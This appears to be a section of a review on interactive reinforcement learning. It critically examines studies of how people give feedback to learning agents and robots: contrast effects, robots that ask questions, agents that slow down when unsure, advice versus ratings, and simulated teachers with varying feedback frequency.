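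In all three games tested (Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout), people rated the middling agent lower if they had just watched a strong one, and higher after a weak one. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. People in the virtual dog experiment similarly judged a step against the dog's earlier behaviour, but here they compared the agent with a different one.

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the effect explains why human feedback both drifts and becomes sparse over time. Their experiments support the claim about drift but could not test the claim about sparseness, because every participant had to rate both videos.

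It is uncertain whether a leaderboard would cause the same effect, because it shows a rival's score but not the rival's play, and the museum visitors sat with their backs to each other's screens. When Ramesh and colleagues repeated the Pong experiment with the game score visible, people still overrated the middling agent after a weak one, but they no longer significantly underrated it after a strong one (p = 0.069).

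If the effect did carry over, the timing would matter more than the harshness. If a teacher marks every move down by the same amount, a TAMER agent still chooses the same moves, because their ranking doesn't change. But suppose a girl presses approval three times for a decent jump early on. Then her father's agent pulls ahead of hers, and she gives a better jump only one press. Her agent predicts 3 for the decent jump and 1 for the better one, so it keeps choosing the worse jump. In simulations with a different kind of learner and programs as teachers, Ramesh and colleagues found that systematically skewed feedback cut performance by 98% in the worst case.

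## Learners that ask questions, slow down or invite advice

A leaderboard gives people a reason to keep teaching, but they still have to work out which of the learner's actions need a response. The learner can make this easier by directing their input to the moments when it needs help. Knox and colleagues proposed that an agent ask for help when it is unsure instead of making bad moves on purpose. Other researchers have tried slowing the learner down when it is unsure, or letting people tell it what to do next.

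### Four ways for a robot to ask

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught Simon, a humanoid robot. They used 24 paper pieces, one for each combination of four colours, three shapes and two sizes. The teacher placed one piece above another and said, for example, "this is a house" or "this is not a house". A house was a pink triangle above a square of any colour, and each piece could be either size. The teacher could also test Simon by asking "is this a house?"

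These labels describe the teacher's own arrangement of the pieces, so they are not evaluative feedback on the robot's actions. The study is still the most direct test of how people react when a learner asks more or fewer questions.

Simon kept a list of every definition of "house" that fitted the examples so far. An arrangement has six features: the colour, shape and size of each of the two pieces. After Simon has seen one house, any of the six may or may not matter, which leaves 64 (2⁶) possible definitions. Simon then asked about an arrangement that fitted half of the remaining definitions. Either answer cuts the list in half, so six such questions reduce it from 64 to 1.

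Including the first house, that makes seven examples. A perfect teacher needs only five: a house, a second house with all three irrelevant features changed, and three non-houses, each with one relevant feature changed. So Simon's questions help by making up for imperfect teaching.

Simon could not move the pieces, so it asked the teacher to swap one, as in "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" If the most useful arrangement differed in both pieces, Simon needed two requests, and the first might produce an arrangement it could already label.

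Each person taught Simon four different concepts, one in each of these modes:

- **Never.** Simon asked nothing.
- **Every turn.** Simon asked a question after every label.
- **Under set conditions.** Simon asked when the teacher's latest examples had taught it nothing, or when few useful examples were left.
- **When invited.** Simon asked only if the teacher said, "Simon, do you have any questions?"

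It is uncertain exactly when Simon asked questions, because the two accounts of the experiment differ. According to the article, Simon asked after one useless example, or when over 80% of the possible arrangements on the table would teach it nothing. In Cakmak's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*, the figures are two useless examples in a row and about 98%.

The researchers told people that they did not have to do what Simon asked and should stop when Simon had learned the concept or seemed to have stopped making progress. The table gives averages from the thesis. Accuracy is the F1 score, which combines how often Simon was right when it said "yes" with the share of true examples it recognized.

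| | Never | Every turn | Under set conditions | When invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per session | 0 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Steps in the session | 19.8 | 20.4 | 21.0 | 20.3 |
| Minutes | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Final accuracy | 77.8% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Teachers (of 24) whose robot learned the exact definition | 6 | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| Teachers' own estimate of the accuracy | 88.1% | 95.3% | 94.3% | 91.4% |
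| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

People taught for about 20 steps in every mode, with or without questions, but the robots that asked questions turned out much better. In the week-long Tetris study, by contrast, the uncertainty display drew almost four times as much feedback with no sign of a benefit.

The design exaggerates some of these differences. Everyone taught the silent robot first, so practice could explain part of the gain in speed and enjoyment. Each mode was also always paired with the same concept ("house" for the silent robot, "snowman" for the one that asked every turn), and many people rated a mode's difficulty by how intuitive they found its concept. Practice is unlikely to explain the whole jump from 6 exact definitions to 20 or more, since six features are hard to cover from memory and the robot's questions covered them.

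### Did teachers know what the robot knew?

In a study by Cakmak and colleagues, people who taught the robot Simon when it asked no questions overestimated its accuracy by 10 percentage points on average, which is a reason to stop too early. People who answered its questions underestimated its accuracy by 4 to 6 points and often kept teaching after it had finished learning, which is why the study found no significant saving in time.

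They conclude that people judged the robot's accuracy better when it asked questions. But the gap between estimated and real accuracy may have shrunk mainly because the robots got better. When Simon asked questions, its real accuracy rose by about 20 points while people's estimates rose by only 3 to 7, and people can't overestimate a robot that scores 100%. People did say they had a clearer idea of what Simon knew (5.1 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 for the silent robot), although the difference was not significant for the robot that asked every turn.

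Some comments suggest that constant questions made people pay less attention. One teacher said the robot that asked every turn "turned my brain off", and another "lost track of what I was trying to teach". Others liked this, and one of the positive comments was "I didn't have to think".

*Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, describes an earlier pilot with nine people. One teacher waited for Simon's requests, built every example it asked for and stopped keeping track of what it could already recognize. When the questions ended, the teacher did not believe that Simon had finished, so they tested it many times and added examples "just in case". About 12% of their examples taught Simon nothing, although it learned all four concepts perfectly.

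In the pilot, Simon asked questions without speaking, by pointing and changing the colour of its ears. Five of the seven people who taught the asking robot did not recognize these gestures as questions, and some thought red ears meant Simon was angry. Their robots averaged 71% accuracy after 32 minutes, compared with 80% after 25 minutes for the two people whose robot never asked. The groups were too small to prove that an unclear question is worse than none, but Cakmak's explanation is reasonable: the gestures gave people wrong ideas about how Simon learned, while the people whose robot never asked worked through the features systematically.

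### Annoyance and control

In the main study, some people complained about constant questions. One wrote that Simon "constantly asked questions, it was annoying", and another that it "made me feel unnecessary". On average, though, people enjoyed teaching the robot that asked every turn slightly more than the silent one, though not significantly so, and rated it the easiest of the four to teach. The questions seem to have annoyed some people a lot and others not at all.

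These sessions were also short. People may tolerate six or seven questions in five and a half minutes but not the same rate over an afternoon.

People felt that they had less control when Simon asked every turn. They rated that mode 4.5 on a scale from 1 (the teacher had complete control) to 7 (Simon had complete control), where 4 meant equal control. They rated the silent robot 2.5 and the other two modes 3.3. Two thirds preferred a robot that waited for an invitation to ask questions over one that decided when to ask. Cakmak and colleagues did not include the silent robot or the one that asked every turn in this choice.

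Some people forgot to invite questions, and others complained about the effort. Four of the 24 robots in this mode did not learn the exact definition, while every robot that asked a question each turn did. People most enjoyed the mode in which they invited questions. It was also the least reliable of the three with questions, but the differences in performance between those three were not significant.

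(The evidence on enjoyment is a little muddled. The article reports that people enjoyed the invited questions significantly more than no questions, but the thesis lists that comparison as not significant and a smaller gain, for the set conditions, as significant. Two columns may have changed places.)

### Which questions people skipped

In Cakmak and colleagues' study, people answered 79% of Simon's questions when it asked every turn, 69% when it asked only under set conditions and 66% when they had invited the question. The researchers had expected people to answer more readily when Simon asked less often.

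The likely reason is that a larger share of the rarer questions were useless. By the time Simon's conditions for asking were met, few useful arrangements remained, and even fewer were one swap away from the pieces on the table. The following breakdown divides the thesis's figures by whether Simon already knew the answer.

| | Every turn | Under set conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions that were useless | 7% | 26% |
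| Useful questions answered | 84% | 87% |
| Useless questions answered | 9% | 17% |

People answered useful questions about equally often in both modes. Several recognized useless questions by testing Simon on the arrangement it had asked for and finding that it already knew the answer. Cakmak and colleagues also suggest that teachers who had been in charge from the start were reluctant to give up control, but this reluctance should have made them skip useful questions too.

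The researchers recommend avoiding useless questions, which make people less confident that answering is worthwhile, and deciding early in the session who leads. Neither step requires a robot to ask less often.

### A dog that slows down when it is unsure

A question interrupts the teacher and calls for an answer. Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, tested a less intrusive signal with 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each participant used rewards and punishments to train virtual dogs to follow commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The dog was not given the meanings of the words. It used a version of SABL to estimate the probability of each possible task, and acted on the most probable one.

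Before each step, the program worked out how long the dog should take:

1. For each direction, it added up the probabilities of all the tasks for which that direction was the best move.
2. It calculated the entropy *H* of these totals, which is 0 when one direction is certainly best and rises as the totals even out.
3. It set the time for the step, in seconds, to 0.5 + 1.5 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (*H* − 0.5))).

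The table applies this rule to four situations.

| Chance that each move is the best one | *H* | Seconds for the step |
|---|---|---|
| One move certain | 0 | 0.51 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 1.81 |
| Four moves at 25% each | 1.39 | 2.00 |

The dog could run even when it was unsure of its task. In a long corridor, for example, every possible task may require leaving by the same door, so the dog can still be certain of its next step.

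Peng and colleagues compared this dog with one that always took half a second per step and one that always took two seconds. They also told some people that the changing speed reflected the dog's confidence. Each person trained one constant-speed dog and one variable-speed dog in the same three environments.

People responded to a larger share of the varying dog's actions when it moved slowly than when it moved quickly (p well below 0.01). Over the whole training, the varying dog received about as much explicit feedback as the fast dog but learned the task in significantly fewer steps than the fast dog did. It took about as many steps as the slow dog but needed less time. The three dogs did not differ significantly in how often people succeeded in training them.

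The varying dog was a good compromise between speed and wasted steps, but the abstract overstates the result by claiming that it "dominates" the others. The fast dog took the least time to learn in two of the three environments, and the two dogs' learning times did not differ significantly overall.

Peng and colleagues say they have no evidence on whether people understood the slowing as doubt. They set the fastest pace at half a second per step after consulting research in which average response times ranged from 0.54 to 1.09 seconds. Even the quickest of those averages is longer than one fast step, so people may have responded to fewer fast steps because they ran out of time. One participant said the slower pace left time to decide whether to reward or punish. Thomaz's gaze experiment with Sophie had the same problem. Testing a dog that slowed down at random moments would show whether the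 match between speed and doubt matters.

Responding to a higher share of steps doesn't necessarily mean that people worked harder. Someone who responds to 30% of steps gives 36 signals a minute when each step lasts half a second, while someone who responds to 60% gives only 18 when each step lasts two seconds. Slowing the learner down gets more feedback per action but may get less per minute.

Trainers gave even more signals when the speed changes were explained to them (p < 0.05), but their dogs did about the same on success, time and steps as the dogs of trainers who heard no explanation. The explanation may have made people more involved, as Peng and colleagues suggest, without making their feedback more useful to a learner that also learned from silence.

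Of the 87% of people who had a preference, 73% preferred the dog that moved at a constant speed, because they found it easier to predict or control. Those who preferred the dog that varied its speed often said that it behaved like a real dog and let them see how well it understood the task.

### Telling the learner what to do

People may also stay more involved if they can steer the learner instead of judging it. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared these two ways of teaching with 20 university students who had no experience of machine learning. The students taught an agent in Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to get out of a valley.

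Ten students rated the car's last action as good or bad, which added 1 to its reward or subtracted 1. The other ten told it to accelerate left or right, and it did so at once. At each step, students in both groups had about half a second to press one of two keys, or could press neither. Beforehand, the researchers told everyone the solution, which is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. Each student taught for one episode and could stop when the car had learned or when they grew tired.

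| | Advice compared with ratings | p |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on which the person responded | Over twice as many | 0.037 |
| Share of steps on which the person responded | Almost twice as high | 0.11 |
| Share of responses that were correct | Almost twice as high | < 0.001 |

Bignold and colleagues write that the people who gave advice were willing to help for longer, but the study measured this in steps, not minutes. People in the two groups responded on an average of 9.15 steps, so if one group responded on twice as many steps as the other, the averages were about 6 and 12. Sessions this short can't show whether advice keeps people involved as training goes on.

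The researchers treated any p-value up to 0.1146 as significant because the groups were small. That cut-off equals the p-value of one of their results, on how well people thought the car followed them. By the usual standard of 0.05, the difference in the share of steps is not significant.

The difference in accuracy is much more solid. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so "almost twice" as accurate means the ratings were right at most a little over half the time, about as often as random presses. These students knew the solution, so ignorance probably wasn't the cause.

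Bignold and colleagues suspect that students' ratings were less accurate than their advice because of the delay between seeing an action and pressing. Suppose the car should accelerate right for the next ten steps, but it accelerates left. The student presses "bad", but by the time the press registers, the car has switched to accelerating right, so the program punishes the correct action. A student who presses "right" just as late still gives correct advice, because the best action is usually the same one step later. The advice was least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, which supports this explanation. TAMER's method of spreading credit over the last few steps might have matched some of the ratings to the actions the students meant.

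Praise may have added to the errors. Two thirds of the ratings were positive, but an untrained car choosing at random among its three actions is right only about a third of the time.

There are several reasons why advice might hold people's attention better:

- **The effect is immediate.** The car obeys on the next step, whereas a rating, like a reward to Sophie, may have no visible effect until later. People who gave advice thought that the car followed them better, though this is the result with p = 0.1146.
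- **It takes less watching.** An adviser can apply one rule and keep pressing the same key. A rater has to see what the car did each time before judging it.
- **It resembles driving.** If the car does whatever the student says, the student is partly playing the game. That could be more fun than marking someone else's play, although the questionnaire offers no sign of it, since most people in both groups were content with how much time they had spent.

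The first two reasons depend on people knowing what to do, and Bignold and colleagues made sure they did by explaining the solution. Even so, the rating group reported a better understanding of the task before they started (p = 0.054), perhaps because judging an action sounds simpler than choosing one.

### When a robot asks, and what it explains

Recent experiments have varied when a robot asks questions and what it tells the teacher, while keeping the number of questions roughly constant. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people wore smart glasses while putting away household objects in a simulated home. They taught a robot facts such as who owned a mug and where it belonged. In one round, people volunteered whatever they thought the robot should know. In another, the robot asked questions after the tidying, and in a third, it asked during the tidying. In both rounds with questions,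 the robot could ask up to three per object, or 15 in a round of five objects.

Overall workload did not differ significantly between the three versions. The questions made it easier to keep track of what the robot still had to learn. When questions came during the task, people also didn't have to recall what they had been doing, but some complained of interruptions. Eleven of the 18 people ranked this version first, while others would rather have finished the job before answering. Unlike in the Simon study, the order of the versions varied between people, so practice is less likely to explain the differences between them.

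Telling people why the robot is asking can improve their answers. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot learned from people's preferences and in some rounds told them which aspect of the task it was unsure about. After ten questions, it had learned a significantly better reward function in those rounds than in the others (p < 0.001). Judging by its statistics, the study had only 12 participants. Some found the hint helpful, but one did not know how much weight to give that aspect, and another preferred to balance all the aspects without help.

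*Asking Smarter Questions* also reports a lower workload than an earlier study found, but this compares separate experiments. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looked for such a reduction within one experiment. Before people guided its arm through a task, the robot either showed them how it would do the task or explained what it did not understand. The robot's behavior had no clear effect on workload, which was low throughout, perhaps because nobody was under time pressure.

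### Confident mistakes and careless answers

Like Sophie, a learner that shows its doubts can still be confident and wrong. Simon had no reason to ask about an arrangement that all its remaining definitions agreed on. Peng's dog moved fastest when it was most certain, so a dog that had settled on the wrong task would run towards it at half a second a step, giving the trainer the least time to object when an objection would matter most. People who give advice can step in whenever they see the car going wrong, whether or not the learner has doubts.

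Wrong advice can also do less harm than a wrong rating. Bignold and colleagues point out that their learner applied each piece of advice only to the current step, so bad advice had no lasting effect. A wrong rating changes the reward that the car learns from, and the error stays in its estimates until later experience corrects it.

Simon's program counted how many examples each definition fitted and kept the definitions with the highest count. If it had deleted every definition that conflicted with a label, one wrong label could have permanently removed the true one. Suppose a teacher labels four houses correctly and then calls a fifth "not a house". The true definition now fits four of the five examples, and a wrong one that happens to exclude the fifth fits all five and replaces it. Two more examples that only the true definition fits will put it back in front, with six of seven against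 five. Such mistakes were rare in the pilot, but each one took extra examples to correct. A robot that asks only as many questions as it needs when every answer is right has no questions left to correct a mistake.

To limit the burden on teachers, designers can lower a learner's score for asking questions. *PACT* (2026), for instance, divides a robot's accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks a question on every other step scores 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6, while one that is right 70% of the time and never asks scores 0.7. The formula counts every question equally, although Simon's teachers answered most of the useful ones and ignored nearly all the others.

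## Simulated teachers and what learners lose when feedback is rare

Penalizing a robot for asking questions makes sense only if it can learn well from fewer answers. Whether it can depends partly on what else it learns from. A TAMER agent learns only from its teacher, but many learners also receive a programmed reward, as Sophie did. For them, rare feedback may slow learning, lower final performance or do no harm.

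To measure what learners lose when feedback is rare, researchers usually use simulated teachers, which are programs that already know the task. When people give less feedback, its quality may change too, and the two effects are hard to separate. With a program, a researcher can separately set how often the teacher responds and how often it is right. After their Mountain Car trial, Bignold and colleagues proposed simulated teachers for future work because the experiments would be faster, easier to control and repeatable.

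A simulated teacher that responds to 10% of actions does so because a researcher set that rate, whereas a person might respond less often out of boredom or satisfaction. Simulations can therefore measure how much learners lose when feedback is rare, but not why people give less of it.

### Frequency and accuracy

*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz et al., 2019) simulated a robot that had to wipe both halves of a table and move a cup out of the way. The robot earned 1 point for finishing and lost 0.01 for every ordinary step. It lost 1 point and the attempt ended if it made a mistake that left the task impossible to continue, such as reaching for the cup while holding the sponge. The study had no human participants, and the teacher was another program that had learned the task alone. It told the robot what to do next instead of judging what it had done.

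The researchers varied how often the teacher gave advice, how often the advice was right (which they call consistency) and how often the robot followed it. They trained 100 robots in each experiment. Raising the frequency of advice from 25% to 100% made little difference to the robots' reward, but more accurate advice made a large difference.

More advice can do harm if some of it is wrong. Suppose a robot obeys all the advice it gets and needs 20 steps to finish a task. If the teacher advises on a quarter of the steps and is right 75% of the time, the robot gets a wrong instruction on about 6% of steps and has a 72% chance of getting at least one per attempt. If the teacher advises on every step, that chance is over 99%.

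Robots that got correct advice on a quarter of the steps and followed a quarter of it earned much more reward than robots that learned alone, although they acted on advice in only about 6% of steps. These robots would therefore have lost little if a teacher had given advice less often but stayed accurate. A teacher who kept up the pace with random signals, as people may have done to lower the uncertainty bar in Tetris, would have harmed their learning.

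Cruz and colleagues found that the program that performed best alone taught less well than one that scored much lower (an average of −0.004 per attempt, compared with 0.111). The best performer scored well because it nearly always took the shorter of two routes through the task, so it had little useful advice for a robot that strayed from that route. The other program had explored both routes about equally, and the robots it taught learned faster and earned more reward. The study compared only one teacher of each kind.

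They did not test any frequency between 0 and 25%, though real teachers often give feedback at rates in that range. Cobot's users, for example, responded to about 5% of its actions. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) simulated teachers who responded to only 1% of steps and were right 80% of the time. In Cart-Pole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, it learned faster with every teaching method they tried than it did alone. In a small Pac-Man game, the feedback made little difference.

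Advice of the same accuracy hardly helped the cleaning robot, probably because a wrong move could end its attempt, while a Cart-Pole learner can often correct a wrong push on the next step.

### Robot arms that need different amounts of feedback

Some earlier simulations favoured as much feedback as possible, some favoured an intermediate amount, and others found that very frequent feedback was not worth the effort. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the best frequency depends on the task and on how much the learner already knows.

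They simulated the arm of a Nao, the small humanoid that Suay used, with two or four moving joints, and a KUKA industrial arm with two, four or seven. Each arm had to reach targets and earned a reward only when it reached one. After each move, there was a fixed probability that a simulated teacher would check whether the hand had moved away from the target. If it had, the learner undid the move and tried another, much as Sophie did after strong disapproval. The researchers tested probabilities from 0 to 99%, with 20 learners at each.

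The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of missed targets compared with learners that had no teacher. Negative numbers are improvements. The researchers chose the "early" point separately for each arm, when its fastest learners had cut their misses to a set level. All tests took place without the teacher.

| Arm | Early, 50% of moves checked | Early, 99% checked | Best result, 50% checked | Best result, 99% checked |
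|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nao, 2 joints | −10 | −6 | −4 | −4 |
| Nao, 4 joints | −37 | −40 | no significant change | +3 |
| KUKA, 2 joints | no significant change | +7 | −4 | −4 |
| KUKA, 4 joints | −26 | +23 | no significant change | +2 |
| KUKA, 7 joints | −28 | +21 | −7 | −2 |

No single correction frequency was best for every arm, or for one arm throughout its training. Near-constant correction helped the four-joint Nao most at the start but made its best result slightly worse. It hurt all three KUKA arms early on, though two of them ended up better than without a teacher.

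Harnack and colleagues suspect that too much correction makes the task too easy. A learner whose bad moves are nearly always undone rarely ends up in a bad position, so it doesn't learn to recover from one, and in the test it has to manage alone. They measured how much easier the teacher made the task by comparing how often an untrained arm missed with and without corrections. The early correction frequencies that worked best cut these misses by about 5% to 22%. For example, if an untrained arm missed 80% of targets alone, the right amount of correction would lower that to about 62% to 76%. They worked out this rule from the same five arms it explains, so it needs testing on others.

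To test whether changing the frequency helps, the researchers trained the two-joint KUKA arm with no teacher at first, then had the teacher check half of its moves, and finally 99%. Over training as a whole, this schedule worked better than any fixed frequency, although performance dipped briefly after each change. They chose it after seeing how fixed frequencies had worked on the same arm, which a designer could not normally do.

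People tend to give the most feedback at the start, which would suit the four-joint Nao but not the two-joint KUKA. Harnack and colleagues compare their simulated teacher to a person who takes breaks, but its breaks were random and spread evenly over training, whereas a person who slows down leaves most of the gaps at the end.

### Early, sporadic and late advice

Yu and colleagues compared different times for giving a small amount of advice, with real people as the teachers. Ten volunteers each completed five runs of 30,000 Pac-Man games on a tiny board with two food pellets and one ghost. Each run took between an hour and an hour and a half. The screen showed the share of steps the volunteer had responded to, which the researchers set at 1% by default to limit how closely people had to pay attention.

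The volunteers gave their advice mainly at the start, at regular intervals, or mainly at the end. Early advice was far more efficient than either alternative. If that is generally true, teachers who give less feedback as training goes on are giving most of it when it helps most.

The comparison favoured early advice, however. The program steadily reduced the weight of human input, so advice counted for 90% of its original weight in game 3,000 and 10% in game 27,000. An ordinary learner also needed about 30,000 games to master Pac-Man alone, so there was less left to teach by the late stage. Yu and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference, and it is unclear whether the result for each of the three timings is based on all 50 runs.

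They also had a simulated teacher give its advice early, and its learners did worse than those taught by people. The simulated teacher had learned one way to win and criticized any move that wasn't part of it, whereas people approved of several good strategies. Even a simulated teacher that is set to always be right can therefore be a poor substitute for a person, and a simulation may underestimate what a learner loses when a real teacher stops giving feedback.

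### Asking only when progress stalls

Some recent learning systems collect less feedback by design. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a learner that collects ratings often at the start of training and gradually less often later. Its rating scale also starts with finer categories for poor behaviour, because nearly all the learner's early behaviour is poor and a teacher with only coarse categories would have to give most of it the same rating.

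A fixed schedule like this takes no account of whether the learner is stuck. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose a program called SPARQ that asks for help only when learning stalls. It tracks a measure of progress, such as the score or the distance to the target, and asks when both of these conditions hold:

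- progress has worsened by more than a set amount, or has not improved for a set number of steps;
- some of its budget of questions remains, and enough steps have passed since the last one.

They tested it without human participants, on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube from a table. When the learner asked for help, a program that knew the task chose the next action.

| When the learner asked | Successful attempts | Share of the question budget used |
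|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ asked about half as many questions as constant asking and succeeded just as often, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task, which made help about equally useful whenever it came. The learner that asked at every step asked only 1.33 times per successful attempt, which implies that an attempt lasted little more than one step. They credit SPARQ with faster and steadier learning than random asking, and with spreading its questions more evenly, which might tire a person less. But the experiment shows only that the learner could manage with half the help, not that SPARQ chooses well when to ask.

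SPARQ would also ask people for help when learning stalls, and some of Suay's teachers gave up on their robot because they saw no progress. A clear request might persuade such a teacher that help is still worthwhile, or it might confirm that the robot is hopeless. Simulated teachers can't show which is more likely, because they answer either way.

Letting the learner choose when to ask for feedback can also change what people report. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a virtual-reality experiment in which people gave feedback on how a robot moved around them. One group gave feedback when they wanted to, and the other when the system asked. Volunteered feedback matched how safe people felt more closely than requested feedback did.

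### Keeping the advice, or imitating the teacher

A learner can also need less feedback if it reuses the advice it gets. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that many learners use a piece of advice once and then discard it, so the teacher has to repeat it whenever the same situation comes up. Their learner stores the advice and applies it again. It can also accept a general rule, such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right", which covers situations the teacher has not seen yet. Learners did well with fewer interactions whether they stored rules or advice about single situations, but the rules needed far fewer.

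The learner also stores mistaken advice, so it relies less on old advice and more on its own experience as training goes on.

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained a model to replace the teacher. Fifty adults with no knowledge of the tasks rated agents in a bowling game, a maze with hidden treasure and a game of hide-and-seek. They gave ratings between −1 and 1 by moving the mouse over a window instead of pressing keys. The program read the rating at every step and added it to the game's own reward, while a neural network learned to predict each person's ratings. After ten minutes the person stopped, and the network rated the agent for another ten.

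In the maze and in hide-and-seek, agents trained this way had success rates up to 30% higher than agents that learned from the game's reward alone, but in bowling there was little difference. These results do not show how much the replacement network helped, because the agents had already had ten minutes of help from a person. Zhang and colleagues assessed the network by showing examples of its ratings on new behaviour. They did not compare their agents with agents whose teacher stayed, or with agents that lost their teacher and got no replacement.

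The interface also makes it hard to detect a drop in attention. A bored person who leaves the mouse resting on the window would still give a rating at every step, so the frequency of feedback would not fall. The network would learn to copy these careless ratings.

It also assumes, as TAMER does, that a person would always give the same behaviour the same rating. Ji and Chen (2025) checked this in *Pref-GUIDE*, using the recorded ratings of the same 50 people, and found cases where very similar behaviour got very different ratings at different times. They suggest that people praise an agent for exploring early on and later expect it to reach the goal. This would fit the virtual dog experiment, but Ji and Chen relied on plots and selected examples, and lapses of attention could also make ratings inconsistent.

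Their solution is to compare ratings only within a five-second window, so that the person's standards have little time to change. Ten ratings in a window give 45 pairs, and the model learns which behaviour in each pair the person preferred. Ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. In a second version, the 50 people's models vote on each pair.

Ji and Chen started from agents saved when the people had stopped teaching, and trained them for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 in the other games, with no new feedback from people. Every replacement took over from the same teacher at the same point, which makes this a better test than the original one. The paired comparisons produced better agents than GUIDE's network in all three games for the 15 people who had done best on a set of cognitive tests, but slightly worse agents in the maze when all 50 people were included.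 Voting, which needs more than one teacher, gave the best agents in every game, and in the maze and hide-and-seek they beat agents trained on a reward that experts had designed.
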